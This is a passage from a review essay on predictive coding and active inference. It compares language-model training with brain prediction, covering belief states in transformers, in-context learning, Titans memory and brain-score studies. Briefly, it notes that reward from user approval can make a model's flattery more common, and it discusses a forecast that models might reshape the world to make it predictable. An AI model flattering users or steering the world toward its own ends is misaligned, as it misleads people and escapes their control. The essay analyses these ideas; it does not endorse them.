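The usual answer is that an animal expects to be fed and warm, so a dark room without food becomes very surprising to it. In the formula, C represents these expectations. A cave animal whose C gives darkness a probability of 0.8 and the other two observations 0.1 each would have a G of 0.223 for staying and 1.609 for turning on the light, so it would stay. Because of the information term, an animal indifferent between the three observations would still turn on the light, but only until it knew what was in the room.

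This answer works if we have independent evidence for the goal distribution C, such as what an animal needs to survive. If we infer C from the animal's behaviour afterwards, we can explain anything it does. Accepting this answer also means accepting that low surprisal alone doesn't explain behaviour, since the same forecast leads to different actions under different goals.

A learner with a fixed corpus doesn't face the dark room problem, because it can't choose its data and can lower its loss only by predicting better. It needs neither a goal distribution nor an information term, and we can't infer from its success whether it would look for informative text if it could.

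The dark room problem returns when the learner chooses its own data. Suppose a training program can take each batch from a file that repeats one letter, a collection of novels or a list of random keys. If it always chooses the file with the lowest loss, it will settle on the repeated letter and learn almost nothing. Choosing the highest loss instead would keep it reading random keys forever. A program that estimated how much it could learn from each file would choose the novels, at least until it had learned what it could from them. In ordinary training the developers choose the data, so any goal distribution behind that choice is theirs. A JEPA network has the same problem internally when it collapses, because it makes its own targets easy to predict.

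### What passive learning leaves out

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this lack of choice separates language models from living things. An organism's generative model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its actions, because the organism's life depends on them. Acting also continually tests the model. For example, someone who watches a barometer learns that its needle falls before storms, but by pushing the needle down and getting no storm, they can also learn that the needle doesn't cause storms.

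Text contains many reports of interventions, so a language model can learn from people's experiments that barometers don't cause storms. During pretraining, however, it can't run experiments to expose its own mistakes. Pezzulo and colleagues go further and argue that this kind of testing is essential to genuine understanding. Someone could reject that claim and still agree that pretraining is passive.

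Raffa and Acciai make a similar distinction in *Free Energy Principle and Active Inference in Neural Language Models*. They think language models and active inference systems share the aim of reducing prediction error, but language models learn from static data, whereas active inference systems seek out information. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) defines a physical agent by a closed loop, in which the agent's actions change the environment that produces its next sensory input.

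A closed loop doesn't require prediction, though. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Pengi, a 1987 system that behaved competently by coupling perception tightly to action. It had no explicit model of its world to make predictions with. A network in pretraining makes predictions but has no loop, and active inference needs both, with the predictions guiding the actions.

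Rao and colleagues, who call the next-token loss a form of predictive coding, list three things that current models lack, the first of which is the integration of action with prediction. A language model can write "This avocado is soft" without ever having pressed an avocado. In the brain, regions that control movement send a copy of each command, called an efference copy, to other regions, which use it to predict the resulting sensory input. Rao and colleagues cite recordings from mice in which researchers could decode an upcoming movement from most of the imaged cortex 25 milliseconds before it began. They propose separate networks for prediction and action, joined by connections like those that carry efference copies.

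Of the three missing parts, only the absence of the first counts against the system claim. The other two are compositional structure, which builds complex representations from reusable parts at several levels, and episodic memory, which stores particular events. These might make a network learn better or more like people do, but they don't affect whether its training minimises prediction error. Rao and Ballard's original network, the standard example of predictive coding, had no episodic memory and took no actions.

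Kulveit and colleagues dispute that passivity is a fundamental difference. They treat a model's outputs as active states because they affect the world when people publish them, carry out the model's plans, connect it to other software or pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects appear in the text that developers use to train later models, and Kulveit and colleagues compare this training to perception. On their account, models in 2023 mainly lacked a fast connection from their actions back to what they perceive, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year and the effects of the previous generation's actions mostly did not reach the new one.

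Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to close the loop between models' actions and their inputs, and predicted that models would become more self-aware as a result. If a person's only sensory input were pictures from dozens of security cameras, knowing their own hair colour would help them find themselves, but waving a hand would work much better. They also predicted that models in a closed loop would learn, from the prediction-error objective alone, to change the world to fit their predictions. Besides a closed loop, this would require training to favour the actions that make the data predictable.

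### When a loop lowers prediction error

Let r_θ be the distribution of text that results when a model with weights θ is in use, and let ℓ_θ(x) be the model's surprisal at a text x. If the text depends on the model, the slope of the average loss has two parts:

E[∇ℓ_θ(x)] + E[ℓ_θ(x) ∇log r_θ(x)].

Descending the first part of the gradient makes the model fit the text better, while descending the second changes how the model acts on the world so that surprising text becomes rarer. Pretraining calculates only the first part, because it treats the text as given. The second part has the same form as a reinforcement learning step with negative surprisal as the reward. A system that followed both would lower its prediction error by learning and by acting, as active inference requires.

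Kulveit and colleagues named three ways the loop might close. In the loosest, one model's outputs enter the next model's training text. This now happens both by accident, through the web, and on purpose, when developers use a model to generate training text.

An assistant's output can lower the next model's loss by changing its training data. Suppose people use one of two equivalent phrases 60 per cent of the time, and an assistant always writes the more common one. If the assistant writes half of the next corpus, that phrase's share rises to 80 per cent, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. The next model can therefore reach a lower loss, although its average surprisal on text written by people rises to 1.12 bits. If the assistant used the phrases in the original proportions, these figures would stay at 0.97 bits.

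The successor benefits, since its training started after its predecessor had changed the text. A model has lowered its own prediction error this way only if we count successive models as one system. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty and require successive models to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another.

Their second route was to train on conversations with users, which some companies now do. Companies usually do this to improve the model's answers, so they use the users' reactions to judge which answers were good, and don't necessarily train the model to predict those reactions. The model could still influence this data. If users approve of flattery, training will make flattery more common because it raises the reward, whether or not it makes users more predictable.

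The third and most direct route was continuous learning, in which every exchange updates the weights. It has not become the normal way to run widely used models, whose weights generally stay fixed between releases.

The bigger change since 2023 has been training models as agents in interactive environments. A coding agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Training then changes its weights according to how well it did. Kulveit and colleagues had counted such environments as a minimal version of the loop. During each task, the model's actions now determine much of what it reads, often within seconds.

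But these agents normally learn from reward, and their training usually leaves the text returned by the environment out of the loss. Suppose an agent can run either a test that is equally likely to pass or fail, or a command that always prints the same message. The test's result has a surprisal of one bit, and the message has none. An agent trained to make its observations predictable would keep printing the message, while one rewarded for working code has a reason to run the test. Interactive training therefore adds the action that pretraining lacks, but it doesn't train the agent to choose actions that lower surprisal. Treating the reward as a goal distribution brings interactive training closer to active inference, but this requires the stipulated observation that reward training needs.

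Of these methods, only reusing model-written text clearly lowers prediction error by changing the data, and it does so as a side effect. Developers could add the missing part of the slope by rewarding an agent for low surprisal, but they would then need something like expected free energy to avoid the dark room problem.

Kulveit and colleagues were right that developers would connect action more closely to training, but their prediction that models would start to make the world more predictable remains unconfirmed. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* still finds the idea that action and perception are inseparable largely absent from mainstream AI. A weaker version of the effect could occur even without the second part of the slope. The weights that lead an assistant to write a phrase also lead it to predict that phrase, so if a later model inherits those weights and trains on the assistant's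 text, training will strengthen the habit. Researchers could look for this by repeatedly retraining a model on a mix of human text and its own, then checking whether its favoured phrases spread faster than they do when a different model writes the added text.

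## Whether a trained model corrects its errors as it reads

Rao and Ballard's network uses the same prediction errors to quickly revise its estimate of the current image and to slowly change its connections. Language model training uses errors only to slowly change the weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends.

When a trained model reads a new token, the software adds it to the context, and the network computes new activations and a new prediction. The software doesn't feed back the probability that the network gave to that token, and no part of a standard transformer subtracts the earlier prediction from the token that came next.

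Training could still lead the network to compare each new token with its earlier prediction if doing so lowered the loss. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions, where the activations contain most of what went into that prediction. But each attention layer can only read what the layers before it computed, and the prediction is complete only after the last layer, so the network would have to compare the new token with an unfinished version of the prediction.

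### Three ways to reach the same belief

Accurate predictions don't show whether a network makes this comparison. Take again the two equally likely sources of text, one in which 80 per cent of the tokens are x and one in which 20 per cent are. After one x, the probability of the first source rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and after another it rises to 0.94. A network could arrive at these numbers in at least three ways:

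1. Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each source by the probability it gives to the new token, then rescale the results to add up to one.
2. Error correction: the network gave x a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Adding 0.6 times the error to the belief gives 0.8. The next prediction is 0.68, the error is 0.32, and adding 0.44 times the error gives 0.94.
3. Counting: each x multiplies the odds on the first source by four and each other token divides them by four, so two x's give odds of 16 to 1.

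Error correction computes a prediction error, but another method can reach the same belief after each token without computing one. From any given starting belief, both methods also change the belief in proportion to the error. Activity that rises and falls with the error is therefore weak evidence that a network computes it.

The same goes for surprisal. As *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) recounts, Roger Levy showed in 2008 that a word's surprisal equals the KL divergence between a reader's beliefs about the sentence after and before the word. These beliefs are about complete sentence structures, including the words, so each new word only rules some of them out. In the wet pavement example, the surprisal was 1.56 bits but the belief about rain changed by only 0.75 bits. Beliefs about the rain and the pavement together change by the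 full 1.56 bits. A reader who correctly updates beliefs about complete sentence structures will change them by each word's surprisal, without necessarily calculating it.

*Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (2026) studied recurrent networks trained to remove noise from their input, not to predict anything. A network of 64 units encoded useful information about what would come next when the noise was moderate, but not when there was little noise, presumably because expectations help to clean up an unclear input. With moderate noise, the changes in the network's state also tracked the prediction error, so neuroscientists recording from it could easily conclude that it was built to signal errors.

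### What the training objective leaves open

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander argues that people who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, next-token training can produce a network whose internal steps look nothing like guessing the next token.

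Alexander's example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), an Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The study found that the model tracks how many characters the line already has. Alexander describes two simple ways to do this. The network could have a separate feature for every count, but a line of 100 characters would then take 100 features. Or it could use a single number that grows with the count, but it couldn't read that number precisely enough. Claude uses something in between, representing each count as a point on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The network adds up the lengths of the tokens to find its place on the curve, and attention heads "twist" the curves to estimate how much room is left.

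Line breaks are tokens, so predicting one is next-token prediction. But a surprising word adds the same amount to the character count as an expected word of the same length.

One objection is that the training objective still limits what a network can learn. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argue this way in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Suppose a source repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit, and the reader doesn't know where in the pattern the text begins. After "01", the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the reader can't tell whether the pattern is about to restart or has just produced its 0. But the token after next is certain to be 0 if the text is "01", and has a 75 per cent chance of being 1 if the text is "10". A network that treated the two texts alike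 would predict the next token as well as possible and the following one badly.

To reach the lowest possible loss, then, a network must preserve every difference in the past that affects the future. This is a theorem for recurrent networks, which carry everything forward in their state. Shai and colleagues only hypothesise it for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. The argument is a good reply to the view that next-token training can produce only shallow statistics. But it doesn't support the process claim, because it concerns what information the network must have, and all three methods in the list above supply the same information.

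### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on text from hidden Markov models, sources that move at random between hidden states and produce tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. Because the researchers wrote the source, they could calculate what an ideal reader would believe about the hidden state after any text.

Shai and colleagues first used a source with three states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the ideal beliefs for all possible texts form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the next token, then used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional activations. They found a plane in which the activations formed the same fractal. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled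 the pairing of beliefs with texts.

Another source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. An ideal observer can hold 36 different beliefs about this source's state, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not those between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later predictions.

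Low loss doesn't guarantee this arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly, but linear regression can't find the beliefs in it. They also say they did not test how the network updates its beliefs.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied that question in single-layer transformers in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Ideal updating revises the belief one token at a time, each belief depending on the last, whereas attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. The researchers found that attention starts from the belief that is correct before any text is read and adds a separate correction for each token. The corrections fade with distance. For one data source, each step back multiplied the weight by 0.55, so a token two places back had a weight of about 0.30. The next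 part of the network then transforms the total into nearly the ideal belief.

Each of these corrections measures how far a single token would move the starting belief. It is the same whether the earlier text made the token likely or unlikely, so it isn't a prediction error. In the two-source example, each x would add 0.3, so two of them would take the belief from 0.5 to 1.1, which isn't a probability. The later step would have to reduce this to 0.94.

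The theory also predicts that if a source switches states often enough, a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative as the token gets further back in the sequence. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network should need two attention heads to track such a source. Networks with one head did perform worse, and adding a second fixed the problem. This is the clearest evidence that a transformer can track beliefs accurately without correcting errors, but it comes only from very small networks and sources.

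Something similar may happen in larger models. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, trained a transformer on a mixture of sources and found that its activity had a component for each source, which grew or shrank with the evidence for that source in the text. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave ordinary pretrained Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, sequences from sources with two, four or eight hidden states. The beliefs were again easy to read out. Replacing the activity from one sequence with that from another usually changed the predictions to match the new belief, at least at certain layers and positions. This shows that the models use the belief, but not how they arrive at it.

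A belief can be readable inside a network even where changing it does not affect what the network does. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studied a model that makes recommendations and receives feedback on them. Inserting a different belief at a single token and layer did not change the model's recommendations, but inserting it at 33 tokens and eight layers did. A random change of the same kind had little effect. In some layers, the belief was still readable but altering it no longer changed the recommendations.

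### Is in-context learning consistent with Bayes' rule?

We can also test a model using only its outputs. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a requirement called the martingale property. If the order of the data doesn't matter, as with coin flips, data that a model generates itself should not change its predictions on average. In the two-source example, a Bayesian reader who has seen one x gives the next token a 0.68 probability of being x. Suppose the reader generates that token from its own prediction. If the token is x, the probability of x for the following token rises to 0.765, and otherwise it falls to 0.5. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is, is still 0.68.

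Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 flips of a simulated coin and had them generate more. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reader, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, departures from that range were more common. When the models were given numbers drawn from a bell curve instead, all except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as they saw more flips.

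Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This may be partly because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each flip has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63 per cent chance within 100. The researchers accept that a general-purpose model can only approximate Bayesian inference, so they kept the sequences short and removed outliers.

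Neither result would show whether a model corrects errors. Suppose a model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new flip. This is pure error correction, and it has the martingale property, since the errors average out to zero when the model generates the flips itself. But it isn't Bayesian, because it gives recent flips more weight than old ones. The counting method also passes the test without using errors.

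### Gradient descent inside the prompt

Research on how transformers learn from examples in a prompt offers a better candidate for error correction. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples while its weights stay fixed.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the number that goes with 3. The rule is to multiply by w, and we start with w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step on half the squared error gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the answer is 3. An attention layer can get the same answer without computing w. It multiplies each example's output by the product of its input and the new input, adds the results, and scales the sum by 0.1: 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.

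When w is zero, the errors are just the outputs, 2 and 4, so this layer doesn't need to compare predictions with outputs, but later layers do. In von Oswald's construction, each layer also replaces the example outputs with the remaining errors, here 1 and 2. The next layer uses these errors to raise the answer to 4.5, closer to the correct 6. A deep network built this way contains real prediction errors and reduces them layer by layer, a little like the settling phase of a predictive coding network.

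Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such networks on random problems of this type, and single-layer networks ended up giving almost the same answers as one gradient step. But these networks used attention without its usual softmax, received each input and output joined into one token, and were never trained on language. The errors also concern the examples in the prompt, not the network's earlier next-token predictions. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, cite work in which transformers trained on similar problems could also use ordinary least squares, which finds w directly by dividing 2 + 8 by 1 + 4, without correcting errors step by step.

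### Signals of error and surprise in large models

Demircan and colleagues looked for temporal difference errors inside Llama 3 70B, a large pretrained model. A temporal difference error is the difference between an earlier estimate of future reward and a newer one. If someone expects 3 points and then reaches a situation worth 5, the error is +2. The model played a simple game in which it made two choices before learning how many points it had won. To find the errors, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split the model's activity into separate features.

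One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. Switching it off made the model play worse, and its choices fitted an error-correcting learner less well. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer didn't worsen that fit.

The researchers also tested the model without rewards. It read a random walk through a network of places, grouped into three communities, and predicted the next place. The relevant error here is about which places will come up over the longer run. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with this error, while no feature had a correlation above 0.18 with the surprisal of the next place. Switching off a feature that tracked the longer-run error reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. (About 25 per cent was the most it could achieve, because each place led to about four others.)

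Next-token training can therefore produce signals that resemble prediction errors and affect what a model does next. Demircan and colleagues don't know which circuit computes these signals. They also selected the best match from many features, so the network may be computing something related but different.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts how much a paragraph of reasoning has raised or lowered the chance of a right answer. Its main interventions, however, were on "value neurons", which encode the chance itself. Silencing value neurons that made up 1 per cent of one layer reduced accuracy on a maths test from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent on average, while silencing random neurons reduced it to 74.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't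 show that the model uses the prediction error.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports the closest thing to a comparison between a token and the model's prediction of it. G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B read a fixed text, added one more token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They varied the added token from very likely to unlikely to isolate its effect. When a token was more surprising than the model's own uncertainty implied, the next prediction tended to be less certain, with entropy rising roughly in proportion to the excess surprise. The effect was about as strong in the pretrained model as in the version trained to be an assistant.

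That alone could happen without any comparison, since odd text is often harder to continue. But G. and Lindsey also found that the model's activity represents the surprisal of the token it has just read. Pushing the activity towards high surprisal made the next prediction less certain, and pushing it towards low surprisal had the opposite effect. Changing several other signals, including the model's representation of its own entropy, had almost no effect, even though they were just as easy to read out.

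This seems to be a learned signal of surprise that the model uses, although how it works is still unclear. It serves a different function from the errors in predictive coding, because surprisal is a single number with no direction. It can raise or lower a model's confidence, but a model that expected "tea" and read "coffee" can't use that number alone to revise its representation of what the text is about.

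The signal may also help a model recognise its own writing. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that deployed language models do not distinguish their outputs from their inputs, and compared this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences. G. and Lindsey tested five assistant models on one another's answers, and each made more confident predictions when reading its own. The pretrained version of Llama did not. A model's own text has low surprisal for it, which could account for part of the effect.

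### Models that learn while they read

Some architectures have error correction built in. At the end of 2024, Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google introduced Titans, a design whose memory is a small neural network that keeps learning after training, updating its weights as the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, and the memory estimates the value from the key. The model then uses the gradient of the squared error to update the memory's weights. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise".

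Suppose the memory has a single weight m, which starts at 0, and a token has a key of 1 and a value of 2. The memory returns 0, so the gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4. With a step size of 0.25, m rises to 1. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is only −2 and m rises to 1.5. The updates shrink as the memory's output gets closer to the value. The simplified attention layer from von Oswald's work instead adds each new pair in full, regardless of what it has already stored, so after two presentations it would return 4.

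Titans also lets old memories fade and carries over part of the surprise from earlier tokens, so that the model can store what follows a surprising event. Other designs use a simpler form of the same correction, called the delta rule. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, uses the delta rule in three quarters of its layers, so at least one current language model has a built-in error signal.

Surprise in Titans differs from surprisal, though, because the memory predicts a value that the network computes from the current token instead of predicting the next token. The size of the gradient depends on how closely the memory's output for the token's key matches that value, so a very predictable token can produce a large gradient and an improbable one a small gradient. Ordinary training on the next-token loss determines how the network computes keys and values, and therefore what the memory has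 to predict. The layers around the memory still don't predict one another's activity, and backpropagation trains them in the usual way.

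## What brain recordings can show about a shared principle

Some neuroscientists use brain recordings to argue that brains and language models share a principle. When people listen to a story, part of their brain activity can be predicted from the internal activity of a language model given the same story. Models that predict the next word better also tend to predict brain activity better. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction.

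The argument is that if brains learn language by predicting words, models that learn the same way should come to resemble them, so a resemblance is evidence of a shared objective. But the resemblance could also come from language itself. Any system that learns English well, for whatever purpose, has to tell nouns from verbs and keep track of who did what to whom.

### How researchers measure the match

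Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, producing a new image every second or two. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes placed directly on the brain, usually in people with epilepsy, and can track changes within milliseconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is similarly fast and measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

To compare a brain recording with a language model, researchers give the model the text that the participant read or heard and save the model's internal activity. They use linear regression to predict the signal at each voxel or electrode from a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units. They fit the weights on part of the recording and test them on the rest. They often call the correlation between the predicted and actual signals the brain score.

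Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate a ceiling, the highest correlation the noise allows, and often divide the model's correlation by it, which can make a modest correlation look impressive. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that their best model reached close to 100 per cent of the ceiling on two datasets, but the ceilings were only 0.32 and 0.17. A model with a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the recording, and the calculation treats the other 90 per cent as noise.

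The regression also fits new weights for every voxel. A high score therefore shows that the model's activity contains information related to the brain's activity, but the model and the brain could organise and use that information differently. Schrimpf and colleagues found that even GPT2-xl with random weights scored about 51 per cent on average across three datasets. No training objective had shaped those weights, so some of the match must come from the network's architecture and the regression.

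### Do better predictors match the brain because they predict?

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with two fMRI datasets and one ECoG dataset. Across models, skill at next-word prediction correlated at 0.44 with the brain score. Skill at other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate significantly with it. This difference was their strongest evidence, because it suggested that prediction mattered more than general ability with language. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, also linked the match between models and brains to word prediction, using recordings of 102 people reading isolated sentences.

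Later work confirmed the correlation but found another explanation for it. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) recorded the brain activity of five people as each listened to about five hours of podcasts. They compared the recordings with 97 sets of features from language models, translation models and other language software. Sets that were better for predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.847. But Antonello and Huth also tested how generally useful each set was by measuring how well it could reproduce the other 96. This measure had a correlation of 0.864 with how well the set matched the brain.

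They then measured how well each set could reproduce the features of a model that translates English into German. These scores had a correlation of 0.780 with the brain score. The reasoning used to infer that the brain's objective is next-word prediction would also imply that the listeners' brains were trying to translate the podcasts into German, which none of them spoke fluently. A more plausible explanation is that features containing many kinds of linguistic information do well on all these measures.

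Antonello and Huth's result doesn't contradict Schrimpf and colleagues' finding that performance on other tasks had no correlation with the brain score. Schrimpf and colleagues tested whether a model's activity could be used to answer particular questions about sentences, while Antonello and Huth tested how much of another model's activity could be reproduced from it.

Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layers are best at predicting the next word, but the match with the brain peaked between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. In the 12-layer version, the ninth and last layers together explained no more brain activity anywhere in the cortex than the ninth alone. If some region represented the next word much as GPT-2 does at its output, adding the last layer should have improved the match there.

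A defender can reply that the brain might learn by prediction even if its activity doesn't represent predictions. After all, next-word training also produced GPT-2's ninth layer. Antonello and Huth find this possible but too vague to test until someone says what it rules out. They regard their results as a reason not to count brain scores in favour of predictive coding, but not as evidence against it.

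Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues asked in 2024 which features of the text produce the match. They found that simple features, such as a sentence's length and position in a passage, together with word meanings taken without context, accounted for much of the match in one of the datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used.

### Activity before a word begins

If listeners predict words, their brain activity should contain information about a word before they hear it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for this in ECoG recordings of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast, in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning. At 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, the embedding of the upcoming word predicted activity up to 800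 milliseconds before the word began.

When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, brain activity before the word matched GPT-2's guess, and activity afterwards matched the word actually spoken. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if the word had high surprisal. In a separate experiment, 50 people tried to guess every word of the podcast and were right 28 per cent of the time. The words they found easy to guess were largely those GPT-2 gave a high probability (r = 0.79).

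But neighbouring words are related, so when someone hears "a cup of tea", brain activity left over from "cup" carries information about "tea" whether or not the listener predicted it. Goldstein and colleagues tried to remove such effects by subtracting the contribution of the previous word and excluding repeated word pairs, and they still found the result. In 2025, however, Schönmann and colleagues found similar patterns when they used the embeddings to predict the sound of the speech instead of brain activity. A sound recording doesn't predict anything, so the pattern alone can't show that the brain does.

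Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reused the same podcast recordings and added about ten hours of MEG per listener. They removed the influence of the eight previous words and still found information about the next word in brain activity before the word began. To test whether this was the same representation that appears when people hear the word, they fitted the regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, where the match was strongest, and applied the same weights to earlier activity.

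If listeners activate "tea" in advance, these weights should also work before the word. They worked only in a narrow window just before it, which could explain at most about 400 milliseconds of the earlier effect. When Azizpour and colleagues removed the part of the earlier activity that correlated with the later activity, the weights no longer worked even in that window, but the activity still contained information about the next word. They conclude that this information does not come from activating the word's representation in advance.

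The brain might still predict words in a different format from the one it uses when hearing them, and this test would miss such predictions. The finding about GPT-2's wrong guesses doesn't settle whether the brain predicts words either. GPT-2 bases its guesses on the preceding words, so a guess also carries information about those words, and a listener's memory of them could produce the match.

Azizpour and colleagues also discuss experiments by Wang and colleagues in which brain activity just before a very predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun named something animate. This is closer to direct evidence of prediction, but the experiments had a one-second pause before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess in a way they normally wouldn't.

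Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories to look for predictions further ahead than the next word. They combined GPT-2's activity for the current word with its activity for a window of seven words ending eight words later, which raised the brain score by 23 per cent. The distance that improved the score most was longer in frontal regions than in temporal ones, and they concluded that higher regions predict further into the future and in more abstract terms. If they are right, the brain shares a general aim of prediction with language models, but not the specific aim of predicting the next token.

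This result has not held up in faster recordings. When Azizpour and colleagues tried a similar analysis with MEG and ECoG, adding the next word improved the match only once people had heard it. Adding earlier words did help, which suggests that the brain keeps representing words after they are over. The fMRI scans were 1.5 seconds apart and the stories had about 2.5 words per second, so a single scan covered nearly four words. Slow scans don't readily explain why words generated by GPT-2 also improved the fMRI match, though by less than the actual next words. But generated words, like GPT-2's guesses, also carry information about what came before.

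### Surprisal and reading times

Another line of research compares people's responses with a model's surprisal instead of its internal activity. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed, the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. Researchers often measure effort by having people press a key to reveal each word and timing the presses. Surprisal predicts these times fairly well. *Linguistics and human brain* reports that surprisal also predicts brain responses such as the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is stronger when the word is unexpected.

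If people's expectations match the statistics of text, then models with a lower loss should fit reading times better. Schrimpf and colleagues found such a trend in data from 180 readers, and for some time larger models did fit better. But in 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that the fit improves with size only up to a point and then gets worse. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, reports that researchers have since found the same decline in four model families, four reading datasets and fMRI recordings. It persists even when the models' training data exclude the texts that people read. So past a certain point, lowering a model's loss makes its surprisal less like a reader's.

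Researchers can defend the theory in two ways. The middle layers of large models still match reading times well, so the problem may lie in using only the final output. People also forget, and models with a limited memory for earlier words can fit human reading times better. Cotterell accepts the second defence if the memory limits come from independent evidence. Otherwise, researchers could explain any mismatch by assuming whatever limit removes it.

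Cotterell's main objection is that surprisal theory can fit any pattern of effort, because the same kind of construction that turned a delivery route into a surprisal also works for reading times. Suppose the three possible next words would take a reader 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. If a language model gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, each 0.59 less than the effort. The amount subtracted changes with the context, but the theory allows the baseline to change too.

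The theory becomes testable when researchers choose the language model without looking at the reading times, but many studies compare dozens of models and report the one that fits best. *surprisal is Not a Theory* adds that models can reach similar surprisals by different routes. It compares three small models using about 52,000 human sentence completions. GPT-2 and Pythia gave these completions very similar probabilities at their final layers (r = 0.92), but Pythia's predictions developed gradually across layers, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. A good fit between surprisal and reading times therefore can't show which process readers use.

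Reading times can also separate surprisal from prediction error. Suppose "coffee" has a probability of 0.01 in two sentences. In the first, the reader gives "tea" a probability of 0.95, while in the second, the reader spreads the remaining probability over dozens of drinks. The surprisal of "coffee" is the same in both, but the prediction error is larger in the first because it includes the failed prediction of "tea". If prediction errors slow reading, readers should slow down more in the first sentence. Steven Frisson and colleagues looked for a slowdown of this kind in eye movements in 2017 and found none.

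Nair and Phillips (2026) cite that study in *Across the Levels of Analysis* and regard the link between language models' success and predictive coding as rhetorical at best. They think researchers should instead test models that run predictive coding. One such model, from 2024, reproduces many findings about the N400, and another, from 2026, predicts natural reading data about as well as language models of similar size. Such tests are more relevant to the brain's mechanism than a brain score is, but matching other models' performance doesn't show that readers use predictive coding.

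### Stricter controls and the defenders' replies

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tested language models more strictly. The models had to predict brain recordings better than several controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between recordings, and lose accuracy in the expected places when Jia removed particular information. None of the 146 overall comparisons passed. The models' activity predicted the recordings better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 tests, but it never also beat the best control.

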